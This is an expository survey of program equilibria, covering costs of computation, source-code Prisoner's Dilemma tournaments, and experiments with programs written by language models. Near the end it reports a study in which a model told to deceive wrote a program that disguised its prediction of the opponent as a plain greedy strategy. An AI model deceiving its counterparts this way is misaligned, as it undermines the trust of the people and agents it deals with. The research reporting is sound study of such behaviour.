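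1. At any given δ, a program that runs long enough loses nearly its whole payoff, so ignoring such long runs changes payoffs very little. Only finitely many programs are left to consider, and Nash's theorem gives an equilibrium among them.
2. The players need one pair of programs that works as δ changes, so the programs have to compute that equilibrium themselves. This would take too long at the true δ. They therefore pretend that time is much more expensive than it is, which gives them a smaller game to solve. As the true δ approaches 1, the pretended one does too, only more slowly.

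The payoffs have to be bounded. If a player who names the integer i receives 2ⁱ, the player always gains by spending a little longer to name a larger integer.

Fortnow and Santhanam's main application is the factoring game. Alice names a number and Bob tries to factor it. The winner gets 2 and the loser gets 1. Bob always wins if running time doesn't reduce payoffs, but under discounting the outcome depends on how hard factoring is. Fortnow and Santhanam make Bob more patient than Alice by relating their discount factors as 1 − δ_B = (1 − δ_A)^c, with c > 1.

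If factoring is easy on average, meaning that a program can nearly always do it in time polynomial in the number's length, then for large enough c Bob wins in every uniform equilibrium. If it is hard on average, there is also a uniform equilibrium in which Alice wins. Suppose Alice's δ is 1 − 10⁻⁶ and Bob's is 1 − 10⁻¹². Alice names a random number of about 50,000 binary digits, which reduces her payoff by roughly 5% if each digit takes one step. Bob gives up immediately and gets 1. Factoring the number would give him a higher payoff only if it took fewer than about 7 × 10¹¹ steps.

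Even if factoring is hard, there is another uniform equilibrium, in which Alice names 2 and Bob's program would factor any number, however long it took. Fortnow and Santhanam think Alice can choose between the two equilibria because she moves first. Their argument is less convincing if Bob has already submitted his program, since he can't change it.

Alice's winning equilibrium also disappears if Bob can choose a different program for each discount rate, because he could then submit a table of factors like the one described earlier. Fortnow and Santhanam's definition rules this out by comparing each program only with alternatives that stay fixed as the discount rate changes.

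### The Largest Integer game

In the Largest Integer game, each player names a positive integer. The player with the larger integer gets $100, and if they name the same one, each gets $50. If computing is free and programs can't read each other, there is no equilibrium. Whatever strategy Alice uses, even a random one, Bob can name an integer so large that he almost certainly wins, and Alice can do the same against Bob. So in equilibrium each would have to get almost $100 on average, but there is only $100 to share. For the same reason, there isn't even an approximate equilibrium.

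Discounting gives the players a reason to stop. Suppose writing each digit takes one step and δ is 1 − 10⁻¹² for both. The players could choose how many digits to write at random, so that the chance of writing at most t digits is 0.01/δ^t, and make every digit a 9. A player who writes t digits then wins with that probability, so the expected payoff is

100 · δ^t · 0.01/δ^t = $1,

whatever t is. At a billion steps a second, each player writes for more than 65 minutes half the time, and never for more than 77. Of the $50 that each could have had, about $49 is lost to delay.

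This is only an approximate equilibrium. One time in a hundred, a player writes the shortest number and can at best tie. Avoiding that number would raise the player's average payoff by half a cent. If the players used the same scheme to get $10 each, avoiding the shortest number would gain a player 50 cents, so a higher payoff gives a stronger reason to deviate. Fortnow and Santhanam report that in every uniform equilibrium of this game, both payoffs approach 0.

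No exact equilibrium exists at any δ above 1/2. A player who names the lowest number that either player ever names can't win, so they earn something only by tying. Since a player can always earn more than 0, both players must sometimes name that number. But adding one more digit would turn the tie into a win, doubling the payoff while adding only one step.

Unequal computers can prevent this waste. Suppose Alice's δ is 1 − 10⁻⁶ and Bob's is slightly above 1 − 10⁻¹². If Bob writes a billion digits, he loses about 0.1% of the prize, but Alice would lose almost all of it by matching him. Fortnow and Santhanam describe equilibria of this kind, in which the faster player wins.

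If the programs can read each other's code, two equally fast players can share the prize. Fortnow adapts the programs from his folk theorem. Each program outputs 1 if the other's text matches the agreed text. Otherwise it runs the other program and outputs the result plus one, so a player who deviates gets nothing.

| Version of the game | Equilibrium | Each player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Free computing, no access to code | None | – |
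| Discounting, no access to code | Approximate only | About $1 in the example, approaching 0 as the approximation improves |
| Discounting, access to code | Exact | $50 minus about 0.00005 cents |

The last row assumes that comparing the texts takes 10,000 steps. The players can also divide the prize unequally by using a jointly controlled lottery to decide who names the larger integer.

Access to code matters more here than discounting. Fortnow says that the game has no equilibrium in earlier models, which don't discount payoffs for running time, but those models also don't allow programs that run forever. If they allowed such programs and gave their owners a payoff of 0, his two programs would be in equilibrium even without discounting.

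Halpern, Pass and Reichman (2019), in *On the Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players*, build a version of the game from computing problems. Each player receives a list of increasingly hard puzzles, and whoever solves more wins. A program's running time may grow as any power of the size of the game. Assuming the puzzles are hard, a slower program can always solve a few more than any given rival, so there is again no equilibrium, not even an approximate one. They add that an approximate equilibrium always exists in such games if players may use any Turing machine.

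### Automata that read each other's code

*Program equilibria and complexity* (Vartiainen, 2007) studies programs that can read each other's code and carry a penalty for their states. Each player submits a finite automaton, which reads the other automaton's description one character at a time, and its final state determines its action. Players may randomize over automata, and an automaton with more states is penalized at least as much as one with fewer. The work is a short set of lecture notes, with proofs that are a few lines long or omitted.

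In matching pennies the winner gets 1 and the loser −1. Without a charge for states, there is no equilibrium. The notes state, without proof, that for any finite set of automata there is another that beats them all. This is plausible because an automaton can remember only a limited amount about the description it reads. However Alice randomises, finitely many automata account for nearly all of her probability, so Bob can win nearly every time by choosing an automaton that beats all of those. Alice can do the same to him. In equilibrium each would have to get nearly 1, but their payoffs sum to 0.

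If the cost of an automaton grows without limit with its size, an equilibrium exists. Turning a certain loss into a certain win gains a player only 2, so no player would use an automaton that costs over 2 more than the least costly one. That leaves finitely many automata, so Nash's theorem applies. The proof is sound, though it assumes that choosing an automaton at random adds no cost.

Vartiainen states that as the charge per state approaches 0, both players' payoffs in matching pennies approach −1, which is as bad as losing every time. In a coordination game where each player gets 1 if they choose different actions and 0 otherwise, the payoff in the best symmetric equilibrium approaches 1. The notes prove neither result. They also assume a bounded cost here, which must be a slip, because the players' total spending in matching pennies would then approach 0 and their payoffs couldn't both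 approach −1.

A simplified model makes both results plausible. Suppose automata come in levels, with level 0 playing a fixed action. Each higher level recognises all the automata below it and plays the best reply to them. Each level adds a fee d. When two automata of the same level meet, each is equally likely to play either action. The table shows what happens in equilibrium if players can choose only among these automata.

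| Fee per level | Matching pennies: levels in use | Each player gets | Coordination game: levels in use | Each player gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20 | −0.95 | 3 | 0.73 |
| 0.01 | 200 | −0.995 | 10 | 0.905 |
| 0.0001 | 20,000 | −0.99995 | 100 | 0.99 |

In matching pennies, a lower fee makes the players use so many more levels that each spends nearly 1 on average and still wins only half the time. In the coordination game, the higher-level automaton adapts to the lower-level one, which benefits both players. They miscoordinate only when their automata have the same level, which becomes rarer as the number of levels grows.

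Fortnow's programs can avoid the waste in matching pennies by agreeing on a text and splitting the payoff. Automata can't compare texts in this way, because no automaton can recognise an exact copy of itself. To recognise one exact text, an automaton needs more states than the text has characters, and its own description has at least one character for each state.

*A Simple Model of Secure Public Communication* (Vartiainen, 2009) describes a game in which a small charge for planning makes the two cooperating players, Alice and Bob, better off. Alice and Bob each get 1 if they choose the same action and Eve chooses a different one. Eve gets 1 if all three choose the same action. Alice and Bob can talk beforehand, but only in public. If planning is free, Eve can understand everything they say, so they get at most 1/4 each.

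Now suppose each contingency in a player's plan costs 0.0001. Alice and Bob arrange 10,000 actions in a grid of 100 rows and 100 columns. Alice announces a random row, Bob announces a random column, and both choose the action where the row and column meet. Alice already knows her row, so she plans for only the 100 columns, at a cost of 0.01. Bob plans for the 100 rows at the same cost. Eve would have to plan for all 10,000 combinations, and each would cost her as much as it adds to her average payoff. She gains nothing by trying, so Alice and Bob get 0.99 each. Their payoff approaches 1 as the charge per contingency falls towards 0, but is at most 1/4 when the charge is 0.

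## Hard time limits in theory and in tournaments

A hard limit doesn't affect a player's payoff as long as the program finishes in time. Suppose each program may run for ten seconds, or 10¹⁰ steps at a billion steps a second. Two copies of DUPOC that check a stored proof in 100,000 steps finish well within that limit. If Alice switches to CooperateBot, she saves those steps, but her payoff is still 3. She has no reason to switch, so the pair is an equilibrium, as it would be if computing were free.

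A player has no reason to keep the check either. The equilibrium fails if players prefer the faster of two programs that earn the same. It can also fail if many players happen to submit CooperateBot, because defecting earns more than cooperating once fewer than a third of opponents would punish it.

### Punishments must finish in time

Fortnow's folk theorem no longer holds under a hard limit, which rules out the slow punishments that discounting allows. His programs punish a deviator by running the deviator's program and responding to its action. If the limit is T steps, Alice can submit a program that counts almost to T and then acts. Bob's program has to compare the texts and also spend at least as many steps running hers as she does, so it runs out of time before it can respond.

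Bob's program could stop the simulation early and play a fallback action, but if that action is fixed, Alice can read it in his program's text and choose her best reply. In matching pennies, this raises each player's floor from 0 to the pure minimax of 1, and no outcome gives both players 1. If programs can toss coins while they run, a random fallback lowers the floor to the minimax value of 1/2. In the Prisoner's Dilemma nothing changes, because defecting at once is already the worst punishment.

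If the rules limit program length as well as running time, players have only finitely many programs to choose from, so at least one equilibrium exists, provided players can choose a program at random before submitting it.

### Simulations that run out of time

A forum post called *A failed solution to open-source game theory* describes BudgetBot, a program that simulates its opponent for up to one second and copies the result. If the simulation hasn't finished by then, BudgetBot defects.

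Two BudgetBots defect against each other. Alice's program starts a one-second timer and runs Bob's, which starts its own timer and runs hers, and so on. The outermost timer started first, so it runs out first, and Alice's program defects before any inner simulation returns an answer.

According to the post, BudgetBot will time out just as readily against εGroundedFairBot, but that depends on ε and on how many nested calls fit within the time limit. If each call takes 10,000 steps, one second is enough for 100,000 nested calls, 50,000 of them to εGroundedFairBot. BudgetBot times out only if none of those 50,000 calls cooperates outright. The chance of that is about 1 in 10²¹⁸ with ε = 0.01, and about 61% with ε = 0.00001.

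A time-out can also hurt the other player. The post proposes a program that inspects its opponent instead of running it. The program edits a copy of the opponent's code, replacing each simulation of itself with "cooperate", and cooperates if the edited code can no longer defect. BudgetBot passes this test because the edit removes everything slow. But in the actual game, BudgetBot has to run the inspecting program. If that takes more than a second, BudgetBot defects against a cooperator, and its owner gets 4. A player might cause this on purpose by setting the timer to a microsecond.

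A reply to the post suggests giving each program an allowance of steps, or "gas", and letting it pass part of this on to the programs it simulates. An inner program then runs out before the one that called it, which still has steps left to react. But players have to decide how to treat a simulation that runs out:

- If it counts as defection, two programs that simply copy each other both defect, because each copies the failure below it.
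- If it counts as cooperation, the two copiers cooperate, but Alice can exploit Bob's. She submits a program that uses nearly its full allowance and then defects. Bob's program can pass on only a smaller allowance, so its simulation runs out, and it cooperates.

εGroundedFairBot can treat running out as defection and still cooperate with its copy, because most chains end in outright cooperation first. With ε = 0.01 and enough steps for 458 nested calls, each program defects by mistake about 1% of the time, and each player averages 2.98. Alice would get the full 3 by submitting CooperateBot, which never makes Bob's program run out. So even an unpriced check can be worth dropping if it sometimes hits the limit. With ten seconds and 10,000 steps per call, the chance of running out is below 1 in 10⁴⁰⁰⁰, so the gain from switching is negligible.

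### Players limited to polynomial time

Theorists often use a time limit that grows with the size of the problem. A polynomial-time program may take any number of steps up to some fixed power of that size. Computation within this limit doesn't reduce a player's payoff, and players can't go beyond it.

The folk theorem shows that repeated games have many equilibria, but finding one may still be hard. Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2013), in *The Truth Behind the Myth of the Folk Theorem*, describe a proof by Borgs and colleagues (2010) that, with three or more players, finding even an approximate equilibrium of a repeated game can be as hard as finding one in an arbitrary one-round game. Computer scientists believe that problem has no fast solution. Borgs and colleagues turn any one-round game into a repeated game with one extra player, then recover the original game's equilibria from those of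 the repeated game.

Halpern and colleagues accept the proof but dispute the conclusion, and they change two assumptions. Borgs and colleagues let a deviating player use unlimited computation, while Halpern and colleagues hold deviators to polynomial time as well. They also let players remember earlier computations, including secret random numbers. If secure public-key encryption exists, a polynomial-time method can then find an approximate equilibrium, which works as follows:

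1. The players repeat an agreed sequence of actions.
2. If one player deviates, the others use their moves in the game to send each other an encrypted random seed.
3. They use the seed to coordinate their punishment, which continues forever. The deviator sees their moves but can't predict them.

Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions about which deviations a player could carry out. If every player faces the same time limit, it seems right to apply it to deviators too. The equilibrium then depends on the deviator being unable to break the encryption.

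The limit also makes the proof harder. A slightly slower program can always do slightly better, so Halpern and colleagues can't find the best reply and show that it gains little. Instead, they convert each deviation into a type of program they can analyse, without lowering its payoff.

The players in this model see each other's actions but not each other's code. In a program game, the programs would have to generate their secret keys while running, because an opponent could read a key written in their code.

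### Tournaments with source code

Several people have organised Prisoner's Dilemma tournaments in which programs can read or run their opponents under a time limit.

| Tournament | Time limit | Length limit | Programs | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Mennen's, 2013 | 10 seconds | none | 21 | random program, mostly defecting |
| Sequel, 2014 | 5 seconds | none | 11 | two simulators, tied |
| Manifold | 1 second | 240 characters | 42 | simulator |

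Mennen announced his tournament on an online forum. Each program received its opponent's source code and played one round against every other entry. A program that ran out of time was scored as if it had cooperated, and its opponent was scored as if the program had defected.

The three top programs scored 39, 38 and 36 points. They ignored the opponent's code and chose at random whether to cooperate or defect, with the winner defecting 80% of the time. Luck strongly affected the scores, since three identical CooperateBots, submitted by different people, scored 24, 26 and 28. One of the three people had planned something more complex but didn't know the programming language well enough to write it before the deadline.

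A forum member reran the tournament 100 times, and a different program came first, with an average of 37.1 points. It cooperated with CooperateBot, but against every other program it waited nine seconds and then defected. An opponent that ran it twice would time out and get 0 points instead of 1. The program that came second in the reruns was designed to simulate its opponents, but in the original tournament it defected against every opponent.

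The nine-second wait didn't earn its author any points directly, but it could lower a rival's score, which helps in a tournament but would be pointless in an ordinary game. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, which mentions Mennen's tournament, discusses how to reward the results of such contests. Mennen's rules at least didn't give a player more points for making an opponent time out than for making it defect.

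Exact text comparison couldn't succeed in this tournament. Programs didn't play against their own copies, and the rules banned copying code from other entrants, so CliqueBot would have defected against everyone. The tournament therefore can't show whether simulation beats text comparison among players who agree on a text beforehand. One program that searched its opponent's code for words such as "quine" and "eval" came last.

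In the 2014 sequel, matches lasted 100 rounds. Programs could run their opponents but couldn't read their code. The most successful ones simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and cooperated if it would. In 963 of 1,000 runs of the tournament, the same three programs reached the final round, cooperated, and tied.

One of the two overall winners limited its simulations to a few hundred milliseconds so that programs simulating it wouldn't time out. Another entry cooperated with any opponent that took more than ten milliseconds to simulate, so a slow defector could have exploited it.

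Nested time limits could also fail in the organiser's software, because an inner simulation could intercept the signal that should have stopped an outer one. While testing, an entrant found that this bug let one program beat another 500 to 0, although both should have timed out and cooperated.

### A simulator in 240 characters

In Manifold's *Which <=240 character program wins the iterated prisoner's dilemma?*, programs played matches of random length, received each other's code, and also played against their own copies. Mutual cooperation gave each player 2 points per game, mutual defection gave each 1, and a player who defected against a cooperator got 3. A program that took more than a second was disqualified from the whole tournament.

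People submitted 62 programs. The organiser rejected eight beforehand and removed another 12 during play, eight of them for syntax errors. None of the 12 had exceeded the time limit.

The winner scored 85 points, one more than each player would have scored if all the programs had always cooperated. Before each move, it ran three simulations to predict what the opponent would do now and what it would do in the next two games if the winner kept defecting. If the opponent would cooperate now and then punish the defections, the winner played tit-for-tat. Otherwise it defected. It avoided an endless chain of simulations by simulating the opponent against tit-for-tat instead of against its own code.

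The next two programs, with 80 and 77 points, had fixed responses to particular opponents. Programs that searched for text did worse. One cooperated only if the opponent's code contained "r = 1", the instruction to cooperate. It scored 55, while DefectBot scored 57. Another cooperated if the texts matched or if the opponent's code didn't contain "Math", which a program needs for random choices. It scored 48, but it cooperated so readily that its score is weak evidence about text matching.

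Simulation was also risky. One entrant submitted a program that would shut down the tournament if it detected that another program was simulating it, which would get the simulator disqualified. The winner avoided this with a custom simulation function that made simulated games look like real ones.

The winner got 19 points more than tit-for-tat over 42 matches, or about 0.46 points per game, which gives a rough estimate of what simulation was worth. If the tournament had deducted more than that for running the simulations, the winner's author would have done better with tit-for-tat against the same opponents. The simulations were useful because the opponents varied, and some were easy to exploit.

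Manifold also hosted a sequel with a 300-character limit and a built-in simulation function that stops after a chosen time. A program that fails to answer within a second gets 0 and its opponent gets 3, so players have more reason to slow each other down than in Mennen's tournament. One entrant reported that simulations of even simple programs often timed out after 200 milliseconds, and thought this depended partly on the computer. A limit on steps would avoid that problem.

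The time limits in these tournaments ranged from one to ten seconds, but the programming language, the scoring and the access to code also varied. No organiser invited entries for the same game under different limits, or subtracted points for running time. The tournaments also had few entrants, many of them new to the language, so the results can't show how a price on computation would change what people submit.

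### Programs written by language models

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, had language models write the programs. They first tested how well models understand such code by having them read 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and predict whether each would cooperate for ten rounds with an opponent that always cooperates. The best model, o4-mini, was right about 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when random strings replaced the names in the code.

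In the main experiment, the model Kimi K2 wrote programs for a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma and for the Coin Game. In the Coin Game, two players collect coins on a small grid, and a player loses two points when the other takes a coin of their colour. Each pair of players went through ten stages. Before writing a new program, the model saw the opponent's previous one, and each program could also read its current opponent's code while running. Some players were instructed only to maximise their score, some to do so cooperatively, and some to deceive the opponent where that helped.

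In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler over time, and variants of tit-for-tat were common, while in the Coin Game they became more complex. One deceptive program predicted its opponent's next move with its own copy of the opponent's simple rule, which avoids nested simulation. The plan for this program included disguising the prediction as an ordinary greedy strategy.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner measured complexity by counting the paths through a program and estimating how hard it is to understand. They report no time limit for the programs, and neither complexity nor running time affected the payoffs. In the population experiments, a limit of 3,500 tokens (word fragments) per query indirectly restricted program length.

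The programs read their opponents' code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. This is likely because the model had already studied the opponent's previous program, so its new program needed to read less. Dropping the check is a less likely explanation, because reading the code didn't lower anyone's payoff.

Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner then simulated populations in which the more successful types of player became more common. In the Coin Game, the players who only maximised their score took over. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a population could settle on either the cooperative or the deceptive type. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner call these outcomes approximate program equilibria, but they compared only three sets of instructions, so a player might still gain by submitting some other program.

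In a separate experiment, two copies of DeepSeek-V3 each wrote a program that was supposed to cooperate with similar code, without agreeing on its exact text. Over ten matches of 20 rounds, the programs cooperated in 85.5% of their moves. After a round of mutual cooperation, they cooperated again 305 times out of 306. The programs were far more tolerant than CliqueBot. But the instructions also recommended starting cooperatively and suggested tit-for-tat as a fallback. Two programs that did only that would have cooperated in every round without comparing any code.
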